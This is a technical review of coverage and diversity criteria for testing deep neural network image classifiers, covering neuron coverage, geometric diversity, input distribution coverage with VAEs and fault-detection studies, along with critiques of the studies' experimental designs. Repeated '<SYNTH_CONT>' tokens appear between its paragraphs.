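In *There is Limited Correlation between Coverage and Robustness for Deep Neural Networks* (2019), Dong, Liu and colleagues compared networks rather than test suites. They trained 25 classifiers on MNIST and CIFAR-10, used three attack methods to make adversarial images for each, and retrained each classifier separately on the images from each method, which gave 100 networks in all. They measured how much of each network the standard test images covered, using neuron coverage, several of its refinements and surprise coverage. To measure robustness, they mainly used the CLEVER score, which estimates the smallest change to an image that could change the network's answer.

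Neuron coverage had weak negative correlations with the CLEVER score, between −0.16 and −0.29. Strong neuron activation coverage had a weak positive correlation, but only on CIFAR-10. Dong and colleagues also found almost no relationship between how much coverage adversarial images added and how much more robust the retrained networks became.

These results are of little help in choosing a test suite. Every network trained on the same dataset was tested on the same images, so any difference in their coverage came from the networks. One network may have neurons that activate more easily than another's.

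Harel-Canada and colleagues instead varied the suites, building 2,095 suites of 100 images each and altering the images with two adversarial attacks. They added a second goal to each attack: to spread activity more evenly across a layer's neurons, which tends to raise neuron coverage. They then measured the share of altered images that the network got wrong.

Eight networks, two attacks and four thresholds for neuron coverage gave 64 possible correlations between coverage and attack success. Only two were strongly positive (above 0.7), 33 were negative, and eight had no value. Changing the threshold alone could reverse the sign. For one digit classifier, the correlation was −0.67 with a threshold of 0 and 0.76 with 0.2.

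The negative results partly reflect the method. As Harel-Canada and colleagues increased the weight of the second goal from 0 to 100,000, the attack's average success rate fell from 65% to 35%. Adding any second goal to an attack will usually make it worse at the original one. The most negative correlation, −0.83, also comes from a network whose neuron coverage varied very little, starting at 96.5% and rising by at most 0.06% of that value.

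The experiment is good evidence against using neuron coverage as a goal when generating tests, which Harel-Canada and colleagues warn about. It is weaker evidence about ordinary test images, and it counts mispredictions instead of faults.

### Estimating the number of faults

Aghababaeyan, Abdellatif and colleagues (2021), in *Black-Box Testing of Deep Neural Networks through Test Case Diversity*, estimated the number of separate faults by clustering mispredicted images:

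1. They ran the tested network on its training and test images and collected every misprediction.
2. They passed these images through VGG-16, a network already trained on a large collection of photographs, which describes each image with 512 numerical features. They added the image's true class and predicted class as two more features.
3. They reduced the number of dimensions with an algorithm called UMAP, because clusters are hard to find in a space with 514 dimensions.
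4. They grouped the images with HDBSCAN, which looks for dense regions and treats isolated points as noise. Each cluster counted as one fault, and they discarded the noise.

Each cluster of mispredicted images counts as one fault, and a test suite detects the fault if it contains at least one image from the cluster. The number of faults can differ greatly from the number of mispredictions. LeNet-5 made 9,270 mispredictions on MNIST, which formed 85 clusters, while a 12-layer network made 2,880 on CIFAR-10, which formed 187.

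To check whether the clusters represented real causes of error, Aghababaeyan and colleagues retrained two CIFAR-10 networks. They added 85% of one cluster's images to the training data, then tested the retrained network on the remaining 15% and on the other clusters. The original network had misclassified all these images. After retraining, the 12-layer network correctly classified 67% of the held-out images from the same cluster and 28% of those from other clusters. For ResNet20, the figures were 69% and 30%.

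The gap of about 39 percentage points suggests that images in a cluster have something in common. But the check covered only the ten largest clusters for each network. It also lacked a control in which the network was retrained without new images, so further training alone may explain some of the improvement. Since the features include the true and predicted classes, a single cause that affects several classes may count as several faults.

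### Suites of equal size

Aghababaeyan and colleagues then tested whether more diverse suites detect more of these faults. Their main measure was geometric diversity. For a suite S whose images have the feature vectors in the rows of a matrix V, it is

G(S) = det(V · Vᵀ),

where det is the determinant and Vᵀ is V with its rows and columns swapped. This is the square of the volume that the feature vectors span. Suppose a suite has two images, each with two features. If the vectors are (1, 0) and (0, 1), the diversity is 1. If the second vector is (0.8, 0.6), which points in a more similar direction, the diversity falls to 0.36. Two identical images have a diversity of 0.

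A single duplicate makes a suite's geometric diversity zero, so the tester has to remove duplicates first. The score is also zero whenever a suite has more images than features. In a trial with sets of 100 images, geometric diversity rose steadily as the number of classes in the set increased from one to ten. A measure based on file compression did not rise steadily, and it took about an hour per set.

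Like manifold combination coverage (MCC) and input distribution coverage (IDC), geometric diversity is computed in a learned feature space without using the tested network. But its feature space is learned from a general collection of photographs, whereas theirs are learned from the network's own training data. Its score is also not a percentage, so testers can use it to rank suites of the same size but not to decide when to stop testing.

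Aghababaeyan and colleagues drew 60 random suites at each of five sizes between 100 and 1,000 images. They calculated the rank correlation between each measure and the number of faults detected separately for each size, so the number of tests could not affect the result. The table summarises 20 correlations per measure, one for each suite size on each of four combinations of network and dataset: LeNet-1 and LeNet-5 on MNIST, LeNet-4 on Fashion-MNIST, and the 12-layer network on CIFAR-10.

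| Measure | Lowest | Highest | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Geometric diversity | 0.25 | 0.39 | 0.31 |
| Standard deviation of the features | 0.03 | 0.34 | 0.18 |
| Top-k neuron coverage | 0.00 | 0.36 | 0.17 |
| Likelihood-based surprise coverage | −0.06 | 0.32 | 0.12 |
| k-multisection neuron coverage | −0.13 | 0.36 | 0.12 |
| Neuron coverage | −0.22 | 0.29 | 0.09 |
| Neuron boundary coverage | −0.30 | 0.32 | 0.06 |
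| Distance-based surprise coverage | −0.25 | 0.30 | 0.03 |

(Top-k neuron coverage is the share of neurons that are among the k most active in their layer on at least one test.)

With 60 suites, a correlation must reach about 0.25 to be statistically significant. Geometric diversity reached that level in every case, while neuron coverage did so in only 2 of 20. A correlation of 0.31 is still weak. Given two random suites of the same size, a tester using geometric diversity would pick the one that detects more faults roughly 60% of the time, compared with about 53% using neuron coverage and 50% by chance.

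The correlations might be stronger for suites that differ more in diversity. Random samples from the same test set tend to be about equally diverse, so there is little variation to measure.

Geometric diversity and the fault clusters also both use VGG-16's features, so a diverse suite might cover more clusters of any kind, whether or not they relate to faults. To check this, Aghababaeyan and colleagues also clustered all the test images, including those the network classified correctly. The number of these clusters in a suite had no significant positive correlation with the number of faults, which makes this explanation less likely.

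In preliminary trials, neither the diversity measures nor the coverage criteria correlated significantly with the plain misprediction rate. A correlation appeared only after clustering merged repeated failures. If this holds more widely, counting mispredictions may not capture the main benefit of a varied suite.

### IDC on growing suites

Aghababaeyan and colleagues first published their study before IDC existed. Dola and colleagues tested IDC in 2023 with a different design, in which each suite contains the one before it. They took one latent dimension and put every test image from the first of its 20 intervals into the first suite. Each later suite added all the images from the next interval, until the twentieth contained the whole test set. They repeated this for each informative dimension of each VAE and counted the mispredictions of three networks per dataset.

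The rank correlation between IDC and the number of mispredictions was between 0.99 and 1 on MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10. It was 1 on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 categories, where the VAE was trained on versions shrunk to 32 × 32 pixels.

These numbers look far stronger than the ones for suites of equal size, but the design almost guarantees them. Take four nested suites with invented results:

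| Suite | Tests | IDC | Mispredictions | Mispredictions per 100 tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 400 | 9% | 4 | 1.0 |
| 2 | 1,000 | 17% | 18 | 1.8 |
| 3 | 1,700 | 24% | 21 | 1.2 |
| 4 | 2,000 | 27% | 32 | 1.6 |

Spearman's rank correlation for n suites is

ρ = 1 − 6 · Σd² / (n · (n² − 1)),

where d is the difference between a suite's ranks on the two measures. IDC and mispredictions put the four suites in the same order, so every d is zero and ρ is 1. The number of tests also puts them in that order, so its correlation with mispredictions is 1 as well. The same would be true of the total size of the image files. IDC's correlation with the last column, which doesn't automatically grow with the suite, is only 0.4.

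Ties in the number of mispredictions have little effect on the correlation. With 20 suites, it would still be 0.99 if five in a row were tied.

A criterion could do badly in this experiment only by levelling off early. For example, if neuron coverage stopped rising at the fifth of 20 suites, its correlation would be about 0.70. The result shows that IDC keeps rising as the suite grows, which is useful, but the number of tests also keeps rising. Dola and colleagues did not run neuron coverage or any other white-box criterion on these suites, so the experiment cannot show that IDC tracks failures better than those criteria do.

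The experiment also shows that mispredictions occur throughout the latent space rather than in only a few intervals, which is a reason to test all of it. It doesn't show that a suite with higher coverage contains more mispredictions than another suite of the same size. Averaged over all possible choices, suites made from five of the 20 intervals contain a quarter of the images and a quarter of the mispredictions. A random quarter of the test set also contains a quarter of the mispredictions on average, although it would normally have much higher IDC because it draws on all 20 intervals. If higher coverage helps at a fixed size, the benefit is more likely to appear in the number of distinct faults, which Dola and colleagues did not estimate.

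### Manifold combination coverage with a limited budget

Byun and colleagues came closer to a fair comparison by giving every criterion the same limit of 10,000 tests. The table shows the resulting failure rates as percentages. For surprise coverage and neuron coverage, which had several settings, it shows the best result. A dash means the paper lists no result.

| Network and dataset | Random | MCC, 5 bins | MCC, 6 bins | Distance-based surprise coverage | Neuron coverage |
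|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet, MNIST | 11.0 | 7.1 | 7.1 | 20.7 | 0.5 |
| Network-in-Network, MNIST | 11.5 | 7.5 | 7.7 | 24.4 | 1.5 |
| ResNet-32, MNIST | 11.0 | 7.7 | 7.6 | 26.6 | 2.1 |
| LeNet, CIFAR-10 | 11.4 | 11.7 | 11.5 | 11.4 | 0.8 |
| Network-in-Network, CIFAR-10 | 1.1 | 11.4 | 11.2 | 15.5 | 2.4 |
| ResNet-32, CIFAR-10 | 11.2 | 11.3 | 11.6 | 17.8 | 3.7 |
| LeNet, Udacity | 16.0 | 34.5 | 46.7 | – | – |
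| Network-in-Network, Udacity | 17.4 | 50.0 | 65.0 | – | – |
| ResNet-32, Udacity | 17.1 | 30.9 | 40.0 | – | 10.0 |

MCC found fewer failures than random selection on MNIST, about as many on CIFAR-10, and two to four times as many on the Udacity driving images. (The 1.1% for random selection on CIFAR-10 is probably a misprint for about 11%.)

The paper's text is more favourable, reporting that most criteria found failures faster than random selection and that neuron coverage was very efficient at first. This seems to contradict failure rates as low as 0.5%.

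Byun and colleagues probably divided the number of failures by the limit of 10,000 instead of the number of tests selected. Neuron coverage stops selecting tests once no image in the pool activates a new neuron. If it stopped after 200 tests, 50 of which failed, its real failure rate would be 25%, but dividing by 10,000 would give 0.5%. The low figures for neuron coverage are therefore probably due more to small suites than to poorly chosen tests.

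This doesn't explain MCC's results on MNIST. If the suite with five bins had run out of new cells before reaching 10,000 tests, the finer grid with six bins should have produced a larger suite and more failures. The two rates are almost identical, so both suites probably reached the limit, and MCC really did find about a third fewer failures than random selection. This may be because the encoder places many badly corrupted digits in the same few cells, and MCC keeps only one from each cell.

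On the Udacity images, the suite with five bins stopped growing early. Dividing by 10,000 would understate its failure rate, so MCC's advantage there may be larger than the table suggests. However, these images came from different driving conditions than the training data, which gives an advantage to a criterion that favours unfamiliar images. The results on the other two datasets suggest that this advantage doesn't carry over.

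The absolute failure rates also need caution, and comparisons within a row are safer. LeNet's test accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 68.9%, so it should fail about 31% of the tests in a random suite, but the reported rate is 11.4%.

### Choosing the images the network is unsure about

Byun and colleagues also tried selecting the images on which the tested network was least certain, a technique called test prioritisation. For a classifier, they measured uncertainty by the entropy of its output,

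−Σ p · ln p,

where the sum runs over the probabilities p that the network assigns to the classes. Probabilities of 0.5 and 0.5 give an entropy of 0.69, while 0.99 and 0.01 give 0.06. For the steering networks, they switched off random neurons, ran the network repeatedly and measured how much its answers varied.

Prioritisation alone worked much better than any coverage criterion. The failure rate rose from 11.0% to 41.0% for LeNet on MNIST, from 11.2% to 43.3% for ResNet-32 on CIFAR-10, and from 16.0% to 65.6% for LeNet on Udacity. Combining prioritisation with a coverage criterion always lowered the rate. With MCC, for example, the rate on MNIST fell from 41.0% to 20.9% or 27.2%, depending on the number of bins.

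Prioritisation serves a different purpose from coverage, though. It requires a large pool of images to choose from and doesn't measure how thorough the chosen suite is. It may also select the same kind of failure repeatedly.

The retraining experiment suggests that finding more failures does not necessarily mean finding more distinct faults. Byun and colleagues selected 1,000 images with each method, added them to the training data and retrained the network. Images that exposed more distinct faults should have improved the network most. On Udacity, prioritisation had found four times as many failures as random selection in the larger suites, but LeNet's average steering error was 0.094 after retraining on prioritised images and 0.088 after retraining on random ones. Byun and colleagues conjecture that many of the failures had the same underlying cause.

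MCC had no clear advantage at retraining either. On MNIST, LeNet reached 98.8% accuracy with images chosen by MCC and 99.0% with random images. On Udacity, MCC cut ResNet-32's error from 0.057 to 0.052 or 0.049, but neuron coverage cut it to 0.045. On CIFAR-10, LeNet's accuracy was 93.7% with every method, which is implausible because the network had reached only 72.4% on its own training data. Overall, MCC did slightly worse than the white-box criteria, and no criterion was consistently best.

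### Predicting how many faults a suite will detect

A coverage score would be more useful if testers could convert it into an expected share of faults. Abbasishahkoo, Dadkhah and colleagues (2023), in *TEASMA*, propose a way to do this separately for each network:

1. Cluster the network's mispredictions on its training data into faults, with the method of Aghababaeyan and colleagues.
2. Draw many random subsets of the training data, from very small to large, with 300 subsets of each size.
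3. For each subset, calculate the coverage score and the fault detection rate, which is the share of all fault clusters that the subset contains at least one image from.
4. Fit a curve that predicts the fault detection rate from the coverage score.
5. Calculate the coverage score of a new test suite and read off the predicted detection rate, along with a margin of error.

Step 5 needs no labels, so a tester can check whether a suite is likely to be thorough enough before paying people to label it. But the method assumes that the test data resemble the training data.

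Abbasishahkoo and colleagues tried it with IDC, two kinds of surprise coverage, and a mutation score. Their mutants are copies of the trained network with small direct changes, such as noise in the weights or a disabled neuron. Making these takes far less time than retraining every mutant, as DeepCrime does. On MNIST, their mutation analysis took less than 49 minutes, while DeepCrime's took over 123 hours.

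They used eight combinations of network and dataset. On the test data, predicted and actual detection rates correlated strongly, with an R² of at least 0.90 for IDC and distance-based surprise coverage and at least 0.94 for the mutation score. (R² is 1 when the points lie exactly on a straight line.) The table gives the typical size of the prediction errors, where 0.10 means ten percentage points.

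| Network and dataset | Curve for IDC | Slope for IDC | Error, IDC | Error, distance-based surprise coverage | Error, mutation score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet-5, MNIST | Straight line | 1.45 | 0.20 | 0.21 | 0.12 |
| 8-layer network, CIFAR-10 | Regression tree | 1.53 | 0.23 | 0.24 | 0.11 |
| ResNet20, CIFAR-10 | Regression tree | 1.62 | 0.25 | 0.26 | 0.12 |
| LeNet-4, Fashion-MNIST | Straight line | 1.48 | 0.15 | 0.06 | 0.09 |
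| LeNet-5, SVHN | Straight line | 1.10 | 0.06 | 0.16 | 0.05 |
| VGG16, SVHN | Quadratic | 1.52 | 0.23 | 0.16 | 0.07 |
| ResNet152, CIFAR-100 | Quadratic | 1.45 | 0.20 | 0.08 | 0.10 |
| InceptionV3, ImageNet | Regression tree | 1.41 | 0.15 | 0.10 | 0.09 |

(A regression tree splits the scores into ranges and predicts one value for each range.)

The average error was 0.18 for IDC, 0.17 for distance-based surprise coverage and 0.09 for the mutation score. (The eight errors listed for surprise coverage actually average 0.16.)

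IDC can have a high R² and still predict the detection rate poorly, because R² measures how close the points lie to a straight line, whatever its slope. A tester would have to multiply IDC's prediction by the slope to get the actual rate. For LeNet-5 on MNIST, a prediction of 40% corresponds to an actual rate of about 58%.

IDC underestimated the detection rate in all eight cases. Abbasishahkoo and colleagues attribute this to IDC not depending on the tested network. Networks make more mistakes on test data than on training data, so test images contain more faults than training images with the same IDC. The mutation score depends on the network, which may be why it adjusts better to this difference, but it took about eight times as long as IDC in these experiments.

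The shape of the curve varied between networks for every measure, so no single coverage target suits them all. A mutation score of 0.8 corresponded to 20% of the faults for VGG16 on SVHN and 80% for LeNet-4 on Fashion-MNIST. For two networks, suites that detected nearly all the faults had a surprise coverage below 40%. IDC has the same problem because it gives a CIFAR-10 suite the same score whichever network is being tested, although the two CIFAR-10 networks had 354 and 191 fault clusters.

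These experiments also left out IDC's out-of-distribution filter because every image came from a standard dataset. They therefore test how well the division of the latent space tracks faults, but not whether the filter helps.

### The effect of suite size

Abbasishahkoo and colleagues did not control for suite size. They analysed subsets of all sizes together, and larger subsets both have higher coverage and detect more faults. On the training data, the rank correlation with the fault detection rate was at least 0.98 for all four measures. Even likelihood-based surprise coverage reached 0.99, although it predicted the test results badly, with actual detection rates up to eight times the predicted ones.

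The correlation between distance-based surprise coverage and fault detection depends heavily on whether the test suites differ in size. It was at least 0.99 when Abbasishahkoo and colleagues analysed subsets of different sizes together, but averaged 0.03 when Aghababaeyan and colleagues compared suites of the same size. Both groups used MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10, and estimated faults with nearly the same clustering method.

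One version of the mutation score is averaged over all tests in a suite, so it doesn't grow with the number of tests. Its correlation with fault detection was below 0.1 for every network.

The number of tests alone should in fact predict the detection rate of a random subset very well. If a fault cluster contains m of the N training images, a random subset of n images detects that fault with a probability of about

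1 − (1 − m/N)ⁿ.

For a cluster of ten images among MNIST's 60,000, this is 15% for 1,000 tests, 57% for 5,000 and 81% for 10,000. Averaging over hundreds of clusters removes most of the random variation. With F clusters, the standard deviation of the detection rate among subsets of the same size is at most about 0.5/√F, which is 0.03 for the 307 clusters on MNIST and 0.01 for the 3,118 on ImageNet. IDC's reported errors on the training data were 0.02 and 0.01. A formula using only the number of tests would therefore do about as well as IDC on random subsets of the training data.

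The same formula would probably underestimate detection on the test data, as IDC did, because it also does not account for the network's higher error rate on that data. The mutation score's smaller errors are harder to explain by size alone.

None of these studies compares IDC with neuron coverage on suites of equal size. Abbasishahkoo and colleagues left out neuron coverage because earlier work had found no significant link between it and faults. Byun and colleagues included it alongside MCC, but the neuron coverage suites probably stopped growing long before 10,000 tests.

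The fixed-size design of Aghababaeyan and colleagues would suit this comparison, but IDC would need a coarser partition than in its main experiments. With 20 intervals and three-way combinations, 100 tests can cover at most 1.25% of the combinations, and 100 tests spread at random would cover about 1.24%. Most suites of that size would therefore have nearly the same score, leaving little variation to compare with the number of faults.

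## How much does the score depend on the generative model and the settings?

Two testers can get different IDC scores for the same images because each has to choose a VAE, a number of intervals, a value of t and a target density. Manifold combination coverage has a similar problem, and Byun did not study how changing its bins and dimensions affects the score. Dola and colleagues did measure how much the choice of VAE affects the IDC score.

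### The same tests under four VAEs

They scored random suites of 1,000 to 10,000 test images with four VAEs per dataset. Two were β-TCVAEs, a type trained to make the latent dimensions less correlated. The third was a FactorVAE, which is trained for the same purpose but uses an extra network. The fourth was a two-stage VAE, designed to match the prior more closely. The last two columns give the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), a measure of how far the latent vectors are from the prior.

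| Dataset | VAE | Latent dimensions | Informative dimensions | MMD, all dimensions | MMD, informative dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | β-TCVAE | 6 | 6 | 0.080 | 0.080 |
| MNIST | β-TCVAE | 8 | 7 | 0.143 | 0.093 |
| MNIST | FactorVAE | 8 | 8 | 0.046 | 0.046 |
| MNIST | Two-stage | 10 | 9 | 0.078 | 0.039 |
| Fashion-MNIST | β-TCVAE | 6 | 4 | 0.237 | 0.073 |
| Fashion-MNIST | β-TCVAE | 16 | 4 | 0.472 | 0.067 |
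| Fashion-MNIST | FactorVAE | 8 | 8 | 0.059 | 0.059 |
| Fashion-MNIST | Two-stage | 16 | 15 | 0.058 | 0.021 |
| CIFAR-10 | β-TCVAE | 32 | 11 | 0.353 | 0.126 |
| CIFAR-10 | β-TCVAE | 64 | 11 | 0.452 | 0.136 |
| CIFAR-10 | FactorVAE | 32 | 25 | 0.120 | 0.087 |
| CIFAR-10 | Two-stage | 64 | 63 | 0.016 | 0.016 |

The two-stage VAEs gave the highest coverage on all three datasets, followed by the FactorVAEs and then the β-TCVAEs. Dola and colleagues repeated the experiment 20 times and compared the VAEs with a rank test. In seven of nine comparisons, the p-value was 7.2 × 10⁻¹², the smallest this test can give for two groups of 20, so all 20 results from one VAE must have been higher than all 20 from the other. However, the researchers trained each VAE only once for this experiment, so the p-values apply only to the twelve models they trained, not to the training methods in general.

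The score's denominator also depends on the VAE. On Fashion-MNIST, three-way coverage is measured over 32,000 combinations with either β-TCVAE, but over 3.64 million with the two-stage VAE. Percentages from different VAEs are therefore not comparable, and a coverage target chosen for one VAE does not apply to another.

Dola and colleagues describe IDC as robust to the choice of VAE. This is true of the general shape of the results, since coverage rose with every VAE and then grew more slowly. A more useful test would be whether different VAEs rank suites of equal size in the same order. The experiment cannot show this because each suite contained the previous one, so the larger suite always scores at least as high, whichever VAE is used.

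### Maximum mean discrepancy

MMD compares two distributions through the similarity of points drawn from them. If x and x′ come from one distribution and y and y′ from the other, then

MMD² = E[k(x, x′)] + E[k(y, y′)] − 2 · E[k(x, y)].

Here E is an average over random draws, and k is a kernel, a function that gives a high value to points close together. When the distributions are identical, all three averages are equal and MMD is zero. For example, with the kernel e^(−(x−y)²/2), comparing the standard normal distribution with a normal distribution of mean 0 and variance 0.1 gives MMD² = 0.577 + 0.913 − 2 × 0.690 = 0.110, so MMD is about 0.33.

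Dola and colleagues advise testers to choose a VAE with a low MMD, because such VAEs gave higher coverage, which they interpret as greater sensitivity. But this link is nearly built into the score. IDC's intervals have equal probability under the prior, so the closer the latent means come to the prior, the more evenly the tests spread over the intervals. (The MMD values do appear to describe the means. In the table, removing noise dimensions lowers MMD sharply, which makes sense only if the values in those dimensions are bunched near zero.)

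Neither a low MMD nor a high score shows that the coordinates describe the images. An encoder that gave every image random coordinates drawn from the prior would have an MMD close to zero, and 10,000 images would score about 71% with it. MNIST's 10,000 test images scored only 59% with one of the β-TCVAEs.

MMD is also hard to compare between VAEs of different sizes. With the kernel above, a mismatch that gives an MMD of 0.33 in one dimension gives only 0.06 if it occurs in each of 63 independent dimensions, because nearly all points are then far apart. Other kernels behave differently, so a tester should check how the number of dimensions affects MMD under the chosen kernel before preferring a large VAE for its low MMD.

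### Why the two-stage VAE scores highest

Dai and Wipf (2019), in *Diagnosing and Enhancing VAE Models*, introduced the two-stage VAE to fix a conflict in training. A VAE has to learn both the surface on which the data lie and how the data are distributed over it. They show that training can neglect the distribution whenever it can still improve the reconstructions slightly.

Their remedy is to train a second, smaller VAE on latent vectors sampled from the first. These vectors fill their whole space, so the second VAE has no surface to find and can fit the distribution. On MNIST, this cut MMD from 2.85 to 0.43, and on CIFAR-10 from 1.08 to 0.00. (These values are not comparable with those in the table, since MMD depends on the kernel.)

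This design could affect IDC because the first VAE fills unused dimensions with random noise, which the second VAE then learns as if it were data. Dola and colleagues seem to have used the second latent space, since they mention that encoding with a two-stage VAE requires two encoders. If so, some of the dimensions they counted as informative may describe noise from the first VAE instead of the images.

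That would explain why their two-stage VAEs kept all but one dimension on every dataset. Asperti and Trentin (2020), in *Balancing reconstruction error and Kullback-Leibler divergence in Variational Autoencoders*, also trained two-stage VAEs with 64 latent variables on CIFAR-10, but counted only 17 active variables, apparently in the first stage and by a stricter rule. A tester could investigate by encoding one image several times, with fresh noise in the first latent space each time, and checking which final coordinates change.

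Another way to choose a VAE is to judge the images it generates. Dola did this with the Fréchet inception distance, which compares the features of generated and real images, and a score for how much of the variety in real images the generated ones reproduce. On SVHN's house numbers, a two-stage VAE scored better on variety (0.769 against 0.742), but a single-stage VAE had the better distance (49 against 62, where lower is better). Both measures also evaluate the decoder, whereas IDC relies on the encoder.

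### Intervals, t and target density

Dola and colleagues chose 20 intervals because, with that many, no full test set scored above 80% with any of their VAEs. Arithmetic nearly guarantees this for test sets of 10,000 images. For a random sample, expected coverage is highest when every combination is equally likely. The table gives this maximum for 10,000 tests.

| Intervals | t = 2 | t = 3 | t = 4 |
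|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100% | 100% | 63% |
| 15 | 100% | 95% | 18% |
| 20 | 100% | 71% | 6% |
| 25 | 100% | 47% | 3% |

With 20 intervals and t = 3, the limit is below 80% whatever the images show, so the setting suits the size of the test sets more than the content of the data. For ImageNet's 50,000 test images, the same setting gives a limit of 99.8%, so a tester might need more intervals to leave room for improvement.

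More intervals do not necessarily capture more detail, though. With 20 intervals, the two middle ones are each 0.13 wide. If a dimension has an encoder variance of 0.1, the standard deviation of the encoder's estimate of an image's position is 0.32, or about two and a half of these intervals. Two images can then cover different intervals even though the VAE barely distinguishes them.

Dola's thesis compares the variety in brightness, slant and pen movement across MNIST suites generated to reach full coverage at different settings. More intervals and a higher t both increased variety, and t had the larger effect. But stricter settings also require more tests. With 20 intervals, full coverage needs at least 20 tests for t = 1 and at least 8,000 for t = 3, so part of the increase in variety probably comes from the number of tests.

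Target density affects the score much less, because at the usual settings it changes only which tests count. For 10,000 evenly spread tests, lowering it from 0.9999 to 0.95 would reduce the score from 71.3% to about 69.5%.

### Cells that almost no input can reach

A tester can reasonably treat an uncovered combination as a missing kind of test only if realistic inputs can reach it, which depends on how much information each dimension carries.

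Some latent dimensions are easy to identify as noise. *Sparsity in Variational Autoencoders* (2018) describes a VAE with 16 latent variables trained on MNIST, in which eight variables had means near 0 and encoder variances near 1. Setting those eight to zero made no visible difference to the generated digits. IDC's noise check would remove such dimensions, but it can keep others that carry only slightly more information.

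The calculation below is not in Dola and colleagues' paper. It relies on what Asperti and Trentin call the variance law. Under this law, if the latent distribution matches the prior, the variance of the means and the average encoder variance add up to 1.

Suppose the encoder variance is 0.9 for every input. The variance of the means is then 0.1, and the average KL divergence is

½ · (0.1 + 0.9 − 1 − ln 0.9) ≈ 0.05.

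This is five times IDC's noise threshold of 0.01, so the dimension counts as informative. But the means have a standard deviation of 0.32, and the outermost of the 20 intervals begin at ±1.64, or 5.2 standard deviations from the centre. If the means are normally distributed, about one input in ten million falls in each outermost interval.

The table repeats the calculation for other encoder variances and a test set of 10,000 images. If the means followed the prior exactly, each interval would receive 500 images.

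| Encoder variance | KL divergence | Standard deviation of the means | Expected images in each outermost interval | Intervals expected to receive at least one image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.15 | 0.95 | 415 | 20 |
| 0.5 | 0.35 | 0.71 | 100 | 20 |
| 0.8 | 0.11 | 0.45 | 1.2 | 20 |
| 0.9 | 0.05 | 0.32 | 0.001 | 16 |
| 0.98 | 0.01 | 0.14 | effectively 0 | 10 |

The last row closely matches the two-stage VAE's Fashion-MNIST dimension with nine unreachable intervals. That dimension's KL divergence appears to be right at the threshold. The calculation predicts that test images will reach only intervals 6 to 15, and they actually reached intervals 5 to 15.

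Real VAEs deviate from the variance law. In Asperti and Trentin's experiments, the sum averaged 0.957 on CIFAR-10 at the end of training and ranged from 0.62 to 1.02 for celebrity photographs. When the sum is below 1, the means vary less for a given encoder variance, so the outer intervals are even harder to reach. But a dimension that is near zero for most images and far from zero for a few could reach the outer intervals more often than calculated.

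Asperti and Trentin count a variable as inactive if its average encoder variance is 0.8 or more, which here is equivalent to a KL divergence of 0.11 or less. Using that rule in IDC would remove most of the unreachable intervals, but also any weak information the inactive variables carry.

Each latent dimension can also appear to match the prior while combinations of dimensions have gaps. *Matching aggregate posteriors in the variational autoencoder* (2023) lists pockets and clusters in the latent distribution among the known shortcomings of VAEs. Realistic inputs may never be encoded into such a pocket, even though the prior assigns it a normal share of probability.

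The training data can help explain why a test suite leaves a combination uncovered. With 60,000 training images and 8,000 combinations per set of three dimensions, each combination would contain 7.5 images on average, and only about one in 1,800 would be empty if all were equally likely. If training images occupy a combination that no test covers, the suite is probably missing inputs that really occur. If they don't, the cause is more likely to be the VAE, or an input so rare that the training data lack it.

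### Entangled features

Even when every interval is reachable, a dimension may mix several features. Dai and Wipf explain that independent latent dimensions need not match concepts such as stroke thickness or slant, and that training without labels generally can't identify those concepts.

Suppose two latent dimensions follow the prior, one for size and the other for slant. Rotating the space by 45 degrees produces two new dimensions that also follow the prior. A decoder that first undoes the rotation generates the same images, so the MMD and image quality don't change.

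The coverage score can still change. Suppose a suite contains every size but only one slant, and each dimension has four intervals. Before the rotation, the suite covers all four size intervals and one slant interval, so its one-way coverage is 5/8. After the rotation, size affects both dimensions, and the same images cover all eight intervals. Two-way coverage can change too. Before the rotation, the tests lie along one row of the grid and cover 4 of its 16 cells. Afterwards they lie along a diagonal, which passes through 4 cells if the slant is exactly at the centre of its range and up to 7 otherwise.

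Dola and colleagues point out that each feature still falls within some interval, but this doesn't guarantee that the same variety gets the same score with different VAEs.

In practice, training favours some rotations over others. *Variational Autoencoders Pursue PCA Directions (by Accident)* (2018) argues that it tends to favour directions like those from principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which data vary most. This could make the dimensions more consistent between training runs, but they still need not match features a person would name.

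VAEs also tend to use the same dimensions for every input, according to *Sparse Autoencoders, Again?* (2025). This suits IDC, which needs one fixed grid, but it suits data such as CIFAR-10 less well, because aeroplanes have wings and animals have legs. If a dimension mainly describes wings, many of its combinations with animal features may not correspond to any realistic image.

### Missing cases and missing detail

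Gaps in the training data are harder to notice than unreachable cells, because a missing feature usually leaves no empty cell. If a driving dataset contains no snow, nothing trains the VAE to reserve a dimension for it, and a test suite without snow could reach 100% coverage. IDC is better at revealing missing combinations of familiar features. If the training data contain rain and night driving separately but never together, the grid may still include a cell for rain at night.

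The VAE can also miss details that the training images do contain. For their ImageNet experiment, Dola and colleagues shrank the images to 32 × 32 pixels to speed up VAE training, although the tested networks had been trained on 224 × 224 images. Each pixel in a shrunken image replaces a block of 49 pixels. Two photographs that differ only in fine texture or a small object may therefore have nearly the same latent vector, even if the tested network classifies one correctly and misclassifies the other.

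That VAE had 33 informative dimensions for ImageNet's 1,000 categories, while the two-stage VAE had 63 for CIFAR-10's ten. So the number of informative dimensions is a poor guide to how varied a dataset is.

Researchers have since begun using other generative models, mainly to create tests. *Latent Anchor-Driven Test Generation for Deep Neural Networks* (2026) uses a VQ-VAE, which replaces continuous latent coordinates with discrete codes. A coverage criterion based on those codes would not need intervals, but it would lose the normal prior that IDC uses to define plausible regions.

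*Feature-Aware Test Generation for Deep Learning Models* (2026) uses StyleGAN, an image generator, and notes that searches of such latent spaces typically involve thousands of dimensions. With 1,000 dimensions and 20 intervals each, three-way coverage would have about 1.3 trillion combinations. The paper's method narrows its search to the dimensions that most affect the tested network's output. A coverage criterion limited to those dimensions would have far fewer combinations, but its score would depend on the tested network.

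## Can the tested network's own features be used instead?

A VAE learns features that describe the training images, whether or not the tested network uses them. The tested network also has its own features, because each input produces a list of neuron outputs that a tester can treat as coordinates. Several criteria model a distribution over these coordinates, so they don't need a generative model. The criteria differ in how they treat inputs far from the training data.

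### Surprise adequacy

*Guiding Deep Learning System Testing using Surprise Adequacy* (Kim, Feldt and Yoo, 2018) proposes measuring how unusual the network's response to an input is compared with its responses to the training data. It calls the list of neuron outputs an activation trace and defines two scores based on it.

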